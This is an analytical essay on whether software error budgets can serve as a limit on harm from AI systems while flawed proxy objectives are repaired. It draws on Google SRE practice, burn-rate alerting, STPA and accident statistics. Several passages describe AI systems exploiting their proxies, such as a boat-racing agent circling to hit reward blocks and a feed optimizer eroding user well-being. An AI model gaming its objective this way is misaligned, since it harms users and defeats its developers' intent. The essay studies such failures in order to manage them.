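# Error budgets as a model for tolerating harm while AI systems are repaired

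## What an error budget is and what applying it to AI harm would assume

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is a way of running large software services in which software engineers, rather than separate system administrators, are responsible for keeping the service up. It began at Google in 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss took charge of a team of seven engineers. In the *Introduction* to Google's book on the practice, published by O'Reilly, he describes it as what happens when a software engineer designs an operations team. Other companies have since copied it. *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering* (McCoy and Forsgren, 2020) found that 43% of the professionals surveyed had an SRE team. Google's book has since been completely rewritten as *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), but the error budget is still standard practice, as the Google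 white paper *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) notes.

Error budgets grew out of a conflict between developers, who get credit for launching features, and operations staff, who get credit for stability. The two goals conflict because roughly 70% of Google's outages come from changes to a live system. In the older arrangement that Treynor Sloss describes, operations teams introduced launch reviews, and developers avoided them by relabeling their launches as "flag flips" or "incremental updates". With an error budget, the two sides agree in advance how much failure is acceptable in a given period, and new releases go ahead as long as the service stays within that amount.

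### From indicator to budget

Any such agreement needs a measurement of how well the service is doing, called a service-level indicator (SLI). Examples are the share of requests the service answers correctly and the time it takes to answer. Engineers cannot always measure what they care about. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the same book, gives the example of delay. Users experience the delay on their own devices, but the company may be able to time only its own servers, so it has to use that measurement instead.

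A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for an indicator over a stated period, for example 99.9% of requests in four weeks. People often confuse it with a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract with users that attaches consequences, such as a rebate, to a missed objective. Google suggests telling them apart by asking what happens if the service misses its target. If there is no explicit consequence, the target is almost certainly an SLO. Google Search has no SLA with the public, but many of Google's business products have SLAs.

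The error budget is one minus the objective. In an example from Google's *Embracing Risk*, a service aims to answer 99.999% of its queries successfully each quarter, so 0.001% of them may fail. A fault that causes 0.0002% of the quarter's expected queries to fail uses 20% of the budget. If the service expects a billion queries, the budget is 10,000 failures and the fault uses 2,000 of them. A looser objective allows a larger share of requests to fail. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, Thurgood (2018) imagines an online game with an objective of 99.9% and a million requests in four weeks, which allows 1,000 errors.

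At Google, the product's managers set the objective, a monitoring system measures actual performance, and the gap between the two is the team's remaining error budget. If none is left, releases stop until the service recovers (a release freeze), with exceptions such as security fixes. While some budget remains, Google wants its teams to use it and beat the objective only slightly, because a large surplus means they could have launched more or taken more risks.

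The objective is also a choice, and the company can change it. In 2006 Google gave YouTube a lower availability target than its enterprise products because YouTube was growing quickly and new features mattered more. A team that has trouble launching features may loosen its objective, which enlarges the budget without improving the service.

### Why Google rejects a target of 100%

Google's engineers think the right amount of failure is more than zero, partly because of cost. In their experience, one step toward perfect reliability may cost 100 times as much as the step before it, while the gain shrinks. In Google's example, raising the availability of a service with $1 million in revenue from 99.9% to 99.99% recovers 0.09% of that revenue, or $900, so an improvement that costs more than $900 is not worth making. Pursuing reliability also slows development, because engineers spend time building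 spare capacity instead of features, and the surest way to prevent outages caused by changes is to stop making changes.

The remaining reason not to aim for perfect reliability is that users would not notice it. They reach a service through a phone or laptop, a home network and an internet provider, all of which fail more often than a very reliable service does. Google measured the typical background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. If a service fails one query in 100,000, users can't distinguish its failures from those background errors. Very high reliability can even do damage, because people come to depend on it. Google introduced planned outages for an internal service called Chubby after it had been more available than its objective required.

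The argument depends mostly on the point about users. Without it, the arguments from cost and speed show only that perfection takes money and time, which is as true of car brakes as of search engines. Treynor Sloss accepts this in the O'Reilly introduction, where he calls 100% the wrong target for "basically everything" but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes.

### Proxies and the time it takes to repair them

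AI systems fail in the same ways as other software, and also in a way that comes from how developers build them. Developers cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they train or tune it to increase a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a proxy objective as one that reflects properties correlated with the intended behavior but separable from it, and warns that the correlation can weaken or break as optimization for the proxy grows more powerful. In one case, developers rewarded a system in a boat race for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

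The general rule is Goodhart's law, commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, 2026).

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a feed that ranks videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue (from clicks or watch time), the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the feed's total value is the sum of these four. Attention is limited, so improving one eventually means reducing another. The model represents this by capping the sum of their squares at 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tune the feed for revenue and engagement quality alone.

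Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 3 each and that diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, for a total of about 18.8. Tuning first raises the total to 20, the most that the constraint allows, with all four at 5. But the designers' proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement, is only 10 at that point, so the optimizer keeps raising it while the total falls. When revenue and engagement reach 6.4 and the other two have dropped to 3, the total is back at about 18.8. The proxy reaches its maximum of about 14.1 when diversity and well-being are at zero, which leaves the total at about 14.1 as well.

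Proxy-driven harm is harm that arises because raising the proxy no longer serves what it stood for. In the example, it is everything lost after the total peaked at 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, optimizing any fixed and incomplete proxy eventually leaves people worse off than when they started if each good thing has diminishing returns and the things left out of the proxy can get bad enough.

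A natural reply is that developers can watch what the system does and correct the proxy when it goes wrong, before it does great damage. Marklund and colleagues accept much of this. Most recorded cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, have been benign, and a designer can typically patch the objective to rule out a particular failure once someone has identified it. But there are too many possible failures to list in advance, so the patch tends to come after the failure.

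The repair period is the time between discovering that a system is exploiting its proxy and deploying a working correction. If the system stays in use, the harm continues throughout the repair. A fault that hurts 100 people a day hurts 300 people during a three-day repair and 3,000 during a thirty-day repair, in addition to those it hurt before anyone noticed. The daily number may also grow if the optimizer is still running.

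Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which continual correction works. Let δ be the time between human updates of the proxy, and let ε be a limit on how fast the system can change the world, so that the system can move the world by at most ε × δ between updates. Around most states of the world there is a neighborhood in which pursuing a proxy built from whatever people care about most at that moment still makes them better off. If a move of ε × δ stays inside that neighborhood, every round of tuning helps, and the corrections add up to steady improvement. If the system changes the world too fast, or people update the proxy too slowly, improvement is no longer guaranteed.

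They also have to assume that the system wastes nothing, so that the feed gives up diversity only where this increases revenue or engagement. Without that assumption, the only policy that avoids a loss in the worst case is to switch the system off immediately. So the claim that developers can keep correcting proxies before the proxies do great damage is about how fast corrections come relative to the damage. It doesn't settle how much harm anyone should tolerate while waiting for a correction.

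### The argument from software to AI

A harm budget would apply the idea of an error budget to AI, measuring harm to people instead of failed requests. A developer would state how much proxy-driven harm it will tolerate in a period, keep the system in service while engineers repair the proxy, and restrict or stop the system if the harm passes the limit.

Similar proposals have already been published. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for governing AI agents inside companies, calculates the budget by multiplying one minus the objective by the number of decisions the agents make. An objective of 99.5% and 20,000 decisions would allow 100 failures. Hallucinated actions, policy breaches and cost overruns all count against the same budget. The company gives its agents more autonomy while plenty of the budget remains and moves them back toward human review as it runs down. *Evaluation Blindness*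 (2026) weights failures by severity, from 0.5 for a low one to 3 for a critical one, and allows customer-facing uses such as service chatbots a weighted total of 5 per 1,000 requests. One critical failure and two medium ones, at 1 each, would reach that limit.

For the software practice to carry over to proxy-driven harm, five things would have to be true.

1. The harms are small and countable enough to add up. An error budget works by addition, and the thousandth failed request counts for as much as the first. Desai (2020), in *When SLOs Attack*, points out that even in software this depends on simplifying assumptions, among them that requests are independent, that errors spread evenly and that all requests are equal. A harm budget needs some version of these for harm to people. The weights in *Evaluation Blindness*, for instance, make six low-severity failures equal to one critical failure.

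2. Developers can measure the harms independently of the proxy and in time. Google calls its monitoring system a "neutral third party" between the teams that share a budget. With the feed, clicks cannot play that part, since clicks are what the optimizer is raising. Someone has to find out by another route what is happening to diversity and well-being, and has to find out soon enough to act within the period that the budget covers.

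3. The action that follows an exhausted budget reduces the harm. Software teams halt releases because changes are a major source of outages; Thurgood cites the 70% figure in explaining his policy. An AI developer might freeze releases, return to an earlier version or cut back what the system is able to do. Whichever it chooses, the choice has to lower the harm that comes from the system people are already using.

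4. Someone will take that action when it is costly. Google's scheme relies on a reliability team with the authority to stop launches. Treynor Sloss adds in the O'Reilly introduction that product developers might not accept a halt for the rest of the quarter unless their management mandates it. A harm budget needs a person or body with similar power, who will use it when stopping means lost revenue or a lost lead over a competitor.

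5. Those who set the budget are entitled to accept the harm. Treynor Sloss treats the choice of target as a product question, to settle by asking what users will be happy with and what alternatives they have. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes dividing a risk budget among an AI system's datasets, hardware and models, puts a prior step before any such choice: the organization must check whether the law permits the intended use at all. A harm budget assumes something further, that whoever picks the number has the standing to pick it for the people who will bear the harm, including any who never used the system.

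## How an error budget is spent, watched and enforced

### The control loop

An error budget allows releases, which cause failures that count against the remaining budget.

*Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of Google's workbook on site reliability engineering, gives the example of an imaginary phone game whose servers answered 97.123% of about 3.66 million requests correctly over four weeks. The team rounds that down to an objective of 97%, which gives it an error budget of 109,897 failures. A bad release that causes 14,066 errors in the four hours before engineers withdraw it uses 13% of the budget. A failed database server that takes 20 hours to restore causes about 72,000 errors and uses 65%. If both happened in the same four weeks, the team would still have about 22% of its budget and could keep releasing.

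The team can also use these numbers to decide what to fix. The server has failed once in five years, but two or three bad releases happen every year. Over time, bad releases use at least twice as much budget as server failures, so improving the release process is the better use of engineers' time.

The people involved have to agree on all this beforehand. Product managers have to accept that performance below the objective is bad enough to justify engineering time. Developers have to agree to reduce the risk to users once the budget runs out, and the operations team has to believe it can meet the objective without exhausting itself. Google also wants a written error-budget policy that says what must be done and by whom, because it thinks that without that commitment the objective is only another figure to report.

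They also need to choose the period. With a calendar month, an outage on the first day can stop releases for the whole month, while the same outage on day 28 may stop nothing because the budget resets before the next release. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) therefore recommends a rolling window of the most recent 30 days. Suppose a service is 20 minutes over budget, and the oldest failures in its window are 15 minutes on one day and five minutes on the next. Two days later, both have dropped out of the window and the service is no longer over budget, if nothing else has broken. The team would probably wait until 20% of its budget was free before resuming releases, so that a minor fault didn't put it straight back over. Google's workbook recommends four weeks rather than 30 days because every four-week window contains the same number of weekends.

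### Burn rate and alerts

Engineers watch the burn rate throughout the window so that they can act before the budget runs out. The burn rate is the observed failure rate divided by the allowed rate. With an objective of 99.9%, the allowed rate is 0.1%. If 0.1% of requests fail, the burn rate is 1 and a 30-day budget lasts 30 days. If 0.2% fail, the burn rate is 2 and the budget lasts 15 days. In a total outage, the burn rate is 1,000 and the budget lasts about 43 minutes.

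The simplest alarm would go off whenever the failure rate over the last ten minutes reached 0.1%. Ten minutes at that rate use only 0.02% of the monthly budget, so, as Google's *Alerting on SLOs* points out, the alarm could go off 144 times a day in a service that was meeting its objective.

Google instead starts from how much of the budget is worth interrupting someone for, and works out the burn rate from that:

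burn rate = share of budget spent × budget period ÷ time taken to spend it

A 30-day budget covers 720 hours. Spending 2% of it in one hour gives a burn rate of 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4. Spending 5% in six hours gives 0.05 × 720 ÷ 6 = 6, and spending 10% in three days gives 0.10 × 720 ÷ 72 = 1. Google recommends these three levels as a starting point for alerts. A page alerts an engineer immediately, while a ticket can wait until the next working day.

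| Budget spent | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Page |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Ticket |

A single alarm threshold would miss too much. If the only alarm went off at a burn rate of 36, a service could run at 35 and use up its whole 30-day budget in 20.5 hours without triggering it.

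Each level has two windows, and the alarm goes off only when the burn rate is above the threshold in both. The long window shows that the fault has used a meaningful share of the budget, since a five-minute window alone would react to faults that had used less than 0.2% of it. The short window shows that the fault is still going on. In Google's example, 15% of requests fail for ten minutes. The five-minute average crosses the threshold almost at once, and the one-hour average crosses it after about five minutes, which starts the alarm. When the errors stop, the one-hour average stays above the threshold for about another hour, but the five-minute average drops below it within five minutes and the alarm ends. The companion page to the 2026 edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* still refers readers to this method.

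The method needs a lot of requests to work well. A service that receives ten requests an hour receives 7,200 in 30 days, so an objective of 99.9% allows seven failures. One failed request uses 13.9% of the budget and raises the burn rate for that hour to 100, which is enough to page an engineer. (Google's text gives the rate as 1,000, but the hour's error rate of 10% divided by the allowed 0.1% is 100.) For most services that is a false alarm. Where each request matters a great deal, Google notes, the alarm comes too late because the failure has already happened.

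Very strict objectives leave no time to react. At 99.999%, a total outage uses up a month's budget in 26 seconds, less time than many monitoring systems take to collect a new reading. Google advises making a total outage very unlikely, for instance by giving each change to 1% of users first. If the change fails for all of them, engineers have 43 minutes to withdraw it before the budget runs out. The same arithmetic would apply to a harm budget, so a developer that allows less harm would have to rely more on preventing it and less on noticing it.

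### Google's example policy

Engineers learn from alerts that they are losing budget, and they follow the error-budget policy when it is gone. Google's published model is the policy Thurgood wrote for his online game. The game's developers release new server code every day and new versions of the app every week, as long as the game has met its objective over the preceding four weeks. If it has exceeded its budget, the team halts all changes, including changes to data, until the game is back within its objective. The only exceptions are security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs, which everyone drops other work to address.

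In the meantime, the developers must work on reliability if a bug in their code or a mistake in procedure used up the budget, or if a review shows that they could make the game less dependent on another system. They may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network problem, or if it was a fault in another team's service and that team has frozen its own releases to deal with it.

The halt applies even to teams that were not at fault. Google defends this in its first SRE book by arguing that everyone shares responsibility for keeping the service up, so a data center failure also reduces the number of releases for the rest of the period.

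Thurgood also allows for errors in the counting. If the monitoring system missed failures that would have put the game over budget, the developers still have to work on reliability. They don't have to if the system counted failures that affected no users.

When a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must hold a postmortem, a written review of what happened and why, even if some budget remains. For the game, that threshold is 200 errors per million requests. The review must produce at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must make fixing it a top priority in the next quarter's plan. Anyone who disputes the calculation or the required action can ask the chief technology officer to decide.

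### A policy that depends on the cause

Other teams at Google are more reluctant to stop releases. Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, work through a policy with four thresholds. Automated alerts first warn the reliability engineers that the objective is at risk. If they can't protect it alone, they bring in the developers. If the 30-day budget runs out and nobody has found the root cause, they block releases and ask for more help. If the 90-day budget runs out and the cause is still unknown, they ask the company's executives for engineers.

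Suppose a faulty update to another system makes half of all requests fail for an hour. With an objective of 99.9%, that hour uses 70% of a 30-day budget. If ordinary errors use another 50%, the service is over budget. Under Thurgood's policy, the team would halt releases. Under the escalation policy, it would not have to if engineers had found and reversed the faulty update and thought a repeat unlikely. Tipton and Bramley explain that the escalation policy deliberately favors development speed. A commentator in SRE Weekly's *Issue #107* still thought Google's escalation policy came across as "almost punitive". Thurgood says his own policy is not a punishment and gives teams permission to concentrate on reliability.

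Another of Tipton and Bramley's scenarios is closer to the repair of a proxy, because the fault stays in service while people look for a correction. A flawed release raises the failure rate to 0.15%, a burn rate of 1.5, and nobody can work out why. The seven-day budget runs out after about five days, and the developers join the search two days later. Their first fixes reach users on day 16 and make no difference. By then, two weeks of daily releases have followed the flawed one, so returning to the old version is impractical. The 30-day budget runs out on day 20 and releases stop. The 90-day budget runs out on day 60, and the engineers appeal to the executives. A deeper investigation then finds the problem in the service's design.

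Users therefore get 1.5 times the permitted rate of failures for more than two months. The freeze on day 20 keeps out new faults and frees developers to look for the old one, but it doesn't lower the failure rate because the flaw is already in the live service. The same would be true of a flaw in a deployed AI model.

### Whether changes cause most failures

A freeze makes sense if changes cause most failures, as they do at Google according to the 70% estimate in the O'Reilly introduction. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* supports that estimate with a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages and new configuration settings triggered 31%, for a total of 68%. Changes in user behavior triggered 9% and hardware triggered 2%.

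The share may be lower elsewhere. In *Incidents*, an analysis of outages at another company, changes were again the most common trigger but accounted for only about a third of the impact. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Google's counts outages while *Incidents* weights them by impact.

How much a freeze helps depends heavily on the share of failures caused by changes. Suppose a service has a burn rate of 1.5, and a freeze prevents every failure caused by changes but no others. If changes cause 70% of the failures, the burn rate falls to 0.45 and the budget recovers. If they cause a third, it falls only to 1, so the service keeps using its full allowance and the budget does not recover.

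Which changes the team stops also matters. According to *Reading postmortems*, which draws on published accounts of outages, the most common cause of really bad outages is a bug in configuration rather than in code. A team that froze its code but kept changing its configuration would leave much of the risk in place. A team also can't always trace an outage to one faulty part. Beyer and colleagues include a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails, and on the safety engineering methods Google is adopting to anticipate them.

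Freezing releases can also cause failures later. If developers keep writing features during the freeze, the unreleased changes pile up and reach users all at once when it ends. Google sometimes freezes a service over Black Friday or New Year, and Hilton and colleagues report that it expects an unusual number of failures in the week afterward. Brush (2020) argues in *Move Fast to Unbreak Things* that the instinct to slow down after an outage is wrong because it makes the next failure more likely. The experience with holiday freezes supports her, at least where developers use the time to build more features.

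### Alternatives to a freeze

In its first book, Google concedes that stopping releases when the budget runs out is a crude form of control. Releases continue at full speed while any budget remains and then stop completely, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control. Google considers it more effective to slow releases down or roll them back while some budget is left.

Hilton and colleagues regard a freeze as a last resort, for when other efforts haven't improved reliability enough. They suggest three ways to avoid one:

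- The company can change how developers divide their time. A team that normally spends 95% of its time on features and 5% on reliability might split it evenly until the service is back within its objective.
- It can pay for spare capacity, such as extra copies of the service in another region. This helps only if a lack of capacity or a regional fault is what has been using up the budget.
- It can declare a reliability incident and appoint one person to study where the budget went and recommend fixes. The company has to commit in advance to giving those recommendations priority.

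All of these let releases continue during the repair. They also require more judgment than a freeze, because the team has to know what is causing the failures before it can tell whether extra capacity or time will reduce them. In the slow scenario, where nobody knew the cause for two months, extra capacity might not have helped.

### Who can stop a launch, and who can change the objective

Google expects developers to police themselves under an error budget. As the budget shrinks, they test more and release more slowly, because they don't want to lose their next launch. This depends on the reliability team's authority to stop launches, since developers have little reason to protect the budget if they can still launch after it runs out.

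Even a team with that authority may have to give way. A company might insist on showing a new feature at an upcoming conference, for example. For such cases, Hilton and colleagues propose a "silver bullet", a right for product managers to override the freeze for one critical feature. They want its use to be rare and burdensome, so the company should treat every use as a failure and hold a postmortem on it.

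The workbook leaves a larger loophole, because developers who dislike a freeze can reopen the rule when it would bind them. If a service has used up its budget and the parties don't all agree that the policy should apply, Google tells them to go back to the policy approval stage. Thurgood's policy avoids a stalemate by letting the chief technology officer decide, but that officer is an executive of the company that wants to launch.

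A team can also escape a freeze by loosening the objective, which Google's first book allows. The workbook recommends loosening the objective if customers are happy even when the service misses it, and tightening it if they are unhappy even when the service meets it.

*Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) gives the example of a service whose 99.9% objective allows 43 minutes of downtime a month, but which keeps being down for 50 to 60. If the company finds that going 50% over budget reduces customer revenue by only 1%, it may decide to lower the objective to 99.5% instead of paying for better reliability. The new objective would allow 216 minutes of downtime a month, five times the old budget, though the service was at most 17 minutes over.

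They warn against raising the budget by 50% every period on the grounds that users don't really care. Four such increases would also take a 43-minute budget to almost 220 minutes. Their safeguard is to write down the data and reasoning behind the objective, so that anyone who wants to loosen it has to show what users lose. This makes a change easier to challenge but doesn't prevent it.

Hilton and colleagues accept that a company may keep releasing new versions of a service that is consistently over its error budget when the users are the company's own employees. The benefit of new versions to the company may outweigh the inconvenience to its staff, and the executives who pay for the software decide how much inconvenience the staff should tolerate.

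## Which harms can be budgeted and which cannot

Engineers can budget for failed requests because such failures are small, alike, reversible and frequent. A user whose page doesn't load can usually try again, and a busy service produces enough failures for its engineers to estimate the rate within hours and see whether a fix has lowered it. The argument for a harm budget assumes that harms from AI share these traits.

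Even failed requests are only roughly alike. Google's *Embracing Risk* distinguishes turning away a new user who is signing up from failing a background request that checks for new email. Google counts each as one failure because the total is still a reasonable guide to what users experience. It also lists harm and loss of trust among the possible effects of a failure, but it measures downtime because some of those effects are very hard to measure.

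Some harms from AI systems nearly fit this pattern. In the kind of feed that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model, one poor recommendation wastes a minute of a viewer's time, and a large feed makes millions of recommendations. A developer could reasonably set a limit on the share that are poor. But the harm is small only if it is spread across many viewers. A thousand poor recommendations shown to one teenager over a few months might do lasting damage, so the developer also has to count how many each person sees.

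Google uses a contacts app to illustrate a failure that doesn't fit an error budget. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers fix the fault promptly and the app keeps running. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers find the fault and clean up. Suppose each fault affects 100 requests out of a million and the objective is 99.9%. Counted as failed requests, each would use 10% of the budget. But the leak might not count, because the server answered those 100 requests, though with the wrong person's contacts. Taking the app down makes every request fail, so Google would deliberately use error budget to stop a harm that the budget might not count.

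### Losses with a budget of zero

Treynor Sloss, who founded the practice, has since narrowed its scope. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX), he and Tim Falzone write that error budgets worked well for web services that were largely stateless, meaning they kept little data between requests. They say Google's products now have losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches, data loss and failures to comply with regulations. They call these "error budgets of zero" and want to prevent such losses entirely, rather than just keep them rare and repair them quickly.

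They look for it in Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a theory of accidents that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. In STAMP, an accident is a loss of control over a whole system, which can happen even if no part breaks. *Constraints and Controls* (Nolan, 2020) retells one of Leveson's cases. During an exercise, a fighter pilot selected a tube holding a dummy missile to fire at another aircraft. An antenna was in front of that tube, so the plane's selection system switched to another tube and fired a live missile. The pilot made no error and the selection system worked as designed.

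Google uses two methods based on the theory. Google describes one, Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST), as a way to review past incidents, and the other, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), as a way to find risks before they cause one. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, teach STPA using the engineers who respond when an online service fails:

1. The engineers list the losses they can't accept, such as loss of revenue, a breach of the law, or injury and death. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that the service delivers data to people who aren't authorized to see it.
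2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, and of the feedback each controller receives.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. Someone might fail to take it, take it when it does damage, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue too long.
4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about. The controller might decide badly on correct feedback, or the feedback might be wrong. The order might never arrive, or the system might not respond to it.

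In one scenario, an engineer orders a rollback to the previous version of a service, but a release freeze that covers all changes blocks it, and the faulty version stays in use. An error-budget policy therefore needs an exception for rollbacks as well as for security fixes.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate the method with a 2021 outage. Google runs a program, the quota rightsizer, that lowers a service's allowance of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than it has. The rightsizer received an incorrectly low figure for one critical service and calculated a new allowance far below what the service was using. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could catch such a mistake, but the system never notified anyone of the pending cut. The cut caused a significant outage when it took effect.

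During those weeks the pending cut used none of the service's error budget, because it had not yet caused any failures. Falzone and Treynor Sloss call this a hazard state, and they prefer to watch for these states because a system can enter one long before an accident. Engineers then have weeks to act instead of the moments between a fault and an outage. The remedies they found involved redesigning other parts of the system, and changing the rightsizer's objective and error budget would not have been enough.

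The evidence that STPA works on Google's systems comes from Google and its collaborators. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that analyses taking a few engineer-weeks each have found hundreds of dangerous scenarios. Thomas and colleagues report that 26 engineer-hours of analysis found seven critical flaws in a design Google had already approved for launch. Neither source gives the number of flaws the analysis missed, which matters most if the limit is zero.

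### How a dangerous system keeps a clean record

A budget also works badly for harms that are rare and large. Suppose system A harms 1,000 people every month, while system B harms nobody in most months but has a 1% chance each month of harming 100,000. Both harm an average of 1,000 people a month. But B has about an 89% chance (0.99^12) of getting through a year without an incident, and about a 55% chance of getting through five years.

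If each system has a harm budget of 1,200 people a month, A stays within it every month. B uses none of its budget in 99% of months, but uses 83 months' worth at once in the remaining 1%. Lowering the budget to 900 would stop A in the first month but would not stop B until after the disaster. If B's developers also followed Google's advice to use up whatever budget remains, they would treat the months without harm as permission to take more risk.

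A longer record adds confidence only slowly. To be 95% confident, from a clean record alone, that the monthly chance of disaster is below 1%, the developer would need 299 months without an incident. That is almost 25 years, and the developer would have replaced the system many times by then.

Airlines have the same difficulty. Barnett and Wang, in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), calculate that an airline averaging one fatal accident a decade has a 37% chance of none in a given decade and a 26% chance of more than one. They criticize a scheme that graded airlines by their fatal accidents. Under that scheme, if two small airlines each had 200,000 departures, one with no fatal accidents would get an A, and one with a single accident that killed one passenger would get an F.

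Rare harms can be counted if there are enough separate chances for them to happen. A company running 100 copies of B would see about one disaster a month and could estimate the rate within a year or two. But this works only if the copies fail independently, which copies of one AI model don't, because they share its flaws.

### Whether small accidents predict large ones

Hochstein (2021), in *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich*, argues against relying on an error budget's record of small failures to learn about rare disasters. Near misses use none of the budget and a major incident far exceeds it, so the budget gives information mainly about minor incidents. Fixing their causes makes a major incident less likely only if the two are connected. Hochstein thinks reducing the risk of large incidents should come first, because they cost a company far more than small ones.

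Hochstein traces the belief in that connection to Herbert Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company, who published a study of workplace accidents in 1931. Heinrich found 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury, a ratio known as the accident triangle. He concluded that preventing the accidents would also prevent the injuries. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, note that Heinrich's original data are unavailable, so nobody can confirm or refute his ratio.

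Hochstein offers counterexamples to Heinrich from Sidney Dekker's book *Foundations of Safety Science*. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig went six years without an injury or incident, and won a government safety award in 2008, before it exploded in 2010. One rig can't show how often a clean record comes before a disaster, but this record is what one would expect from system B. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that deaths in Finnish construction were lower where the accident rate was higher. Yorio and Moore cite this work as evidence that minor and severe accidents have different causes, which would explain why the two need not rise and fall together.

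Hochstein's airline example is weaker than his summary suggests. Barnett and Wang compared major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996 and found that those with more nonfatal incidents had a somewhat lower risk of passenger deaths. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents alone and −0.34 for serious accidents alone. They don't test whether chance could explain these correlations. With ten airlines, for example, a correlation would have to reach about ±0.63 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. In the same article, they find that chance could explain the differences in passenger deaths among seven large airlines over a similar period. If those differences were mostly chance, passenger deaths wouldn't correlate reliably with incidents or anything else.

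So the airline figures support Barnett and Wang's conclusion that the number of nonfatal events is a poor measure of an airline's current safety, but they don't establish that more incidents mean fewer deaths. Barnett and Wang still want safety staff to learn what they can from every nonfatal event. The postmortems in an error-budget policy serve that purpose better than the budget does. Hochstein similarly prefers to follow up signals such as a near miss that affected no customers or an offhand remark in a chat channel.

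The best reply to Hochstein is a study of American mines. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 to test whether a mine's less serious accidents in one year predicted a fatal accident there the next year. Each type of accident they examined did so when analyzed separately. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a fatal accident by 6.63, and each additional reportable event without an injury multiplied them by 1.08.

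Much of this was due to mine size, since mines where people work more hours tend to have more accidents of every kind. When Yorio and Moore controlled for hours worked and for the other kinds of accident, the figures fell to 1.37 and 1.02. Both remained statistically significant, but the figures for injuries that caused lost working days and for injuries that needed only medical treatment did not.

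The researchers found a stronger relationship when they added up the days each mine's workers lost to injuries or spent on restricted duty. Mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a fatal accident the next year as mines with none, after controlling for hours. The researchers chose the cutoffs after trying several on the same data, which tends to make a result look stronger than it is.

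Lesser accidents therefore give some warning of fatal ones, and a developer would be wrong to ignore them. The warning is less useful for a disaster like system B's, because the studies test whether small accidents predict a death, not how many people will die. Yorio and Moore recorded only whether a mine had a fatal accident in a given year, so that a single catastrophe would not distort the results. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Upper Big Branch disaster of 2010, which killed 29 miners and counts in the data as one fatal event.

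Even when small accidents predict deaths, preventing the accidents would not necessarily prevent the deaths. Moore and colleagues report that handling materials and using hand tools caused 56% of the injuries that needed only medical treatment, but neither is among the ten leading causes of death. Dust explosions caused 9% of the deaths but are not among the ten leading causes of any class of lesser injury. A mine that addressed its most common injuries first would buy gloves and lifting equipment before controlling dust.

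### Whether a limit of zero is usable

Nobody can guarantee that a running service will stay within a limit of zero harm. In an error budget, that limit means an objective of 100%, which Treynor Sloss called the wrong target for almost everything. The burn rate is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by an allowed rate of zero. The first failure exceeds the budget, so engineers get no warning and can act only after somebody has been harmed.

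A limit of zero may even do damage if managers treat it as a slogan. A study by Sherratt and Dainty, which Hochstein also takes from Dekker, found more major injuries and deaths at British construction companies with a zero-accident policy than at companies without one. This doesn't prove that the policy caused them, since companies that do more dangerous work may be more likely to adopt it, but it does show that announcing a goal of zero isn't enough to reach it.

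Zero is more useful as an instruction. Thomas and colleagues pair each prohibition with a response. The service must deliver data only to people authorized to see it, and the security and legal teams must be told if anyone else receives it. Nolan describes the same pairing for a public water supply, where the water must meet the standards and the authorities must reduce the public's exposure if it doesn't, for instance by telling people to boil it. Engineers can follow the second rule even though they can't be sure of keeping the first. For the contacts app, the response is to take the service down after the first confirmed leak, without discussing how much budget is left.

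A developer can combine limits of this kind with ordinary budgets by sorting harms into severity classes and counting each class against its own limit. An AI assistant might have one class for wrong answers that users can easily correct, with a monthly budget. A second might cover mistaken payments that a bank can reverse, with a much smaller budget and a review of every case. A third might cover leaks of private data and deaths, with a limit of zero. Nolan's examples for a single software service include both a 0.1% ceiling on errors and a ban on losing user data, so the method allows both kinds of limit in one service.

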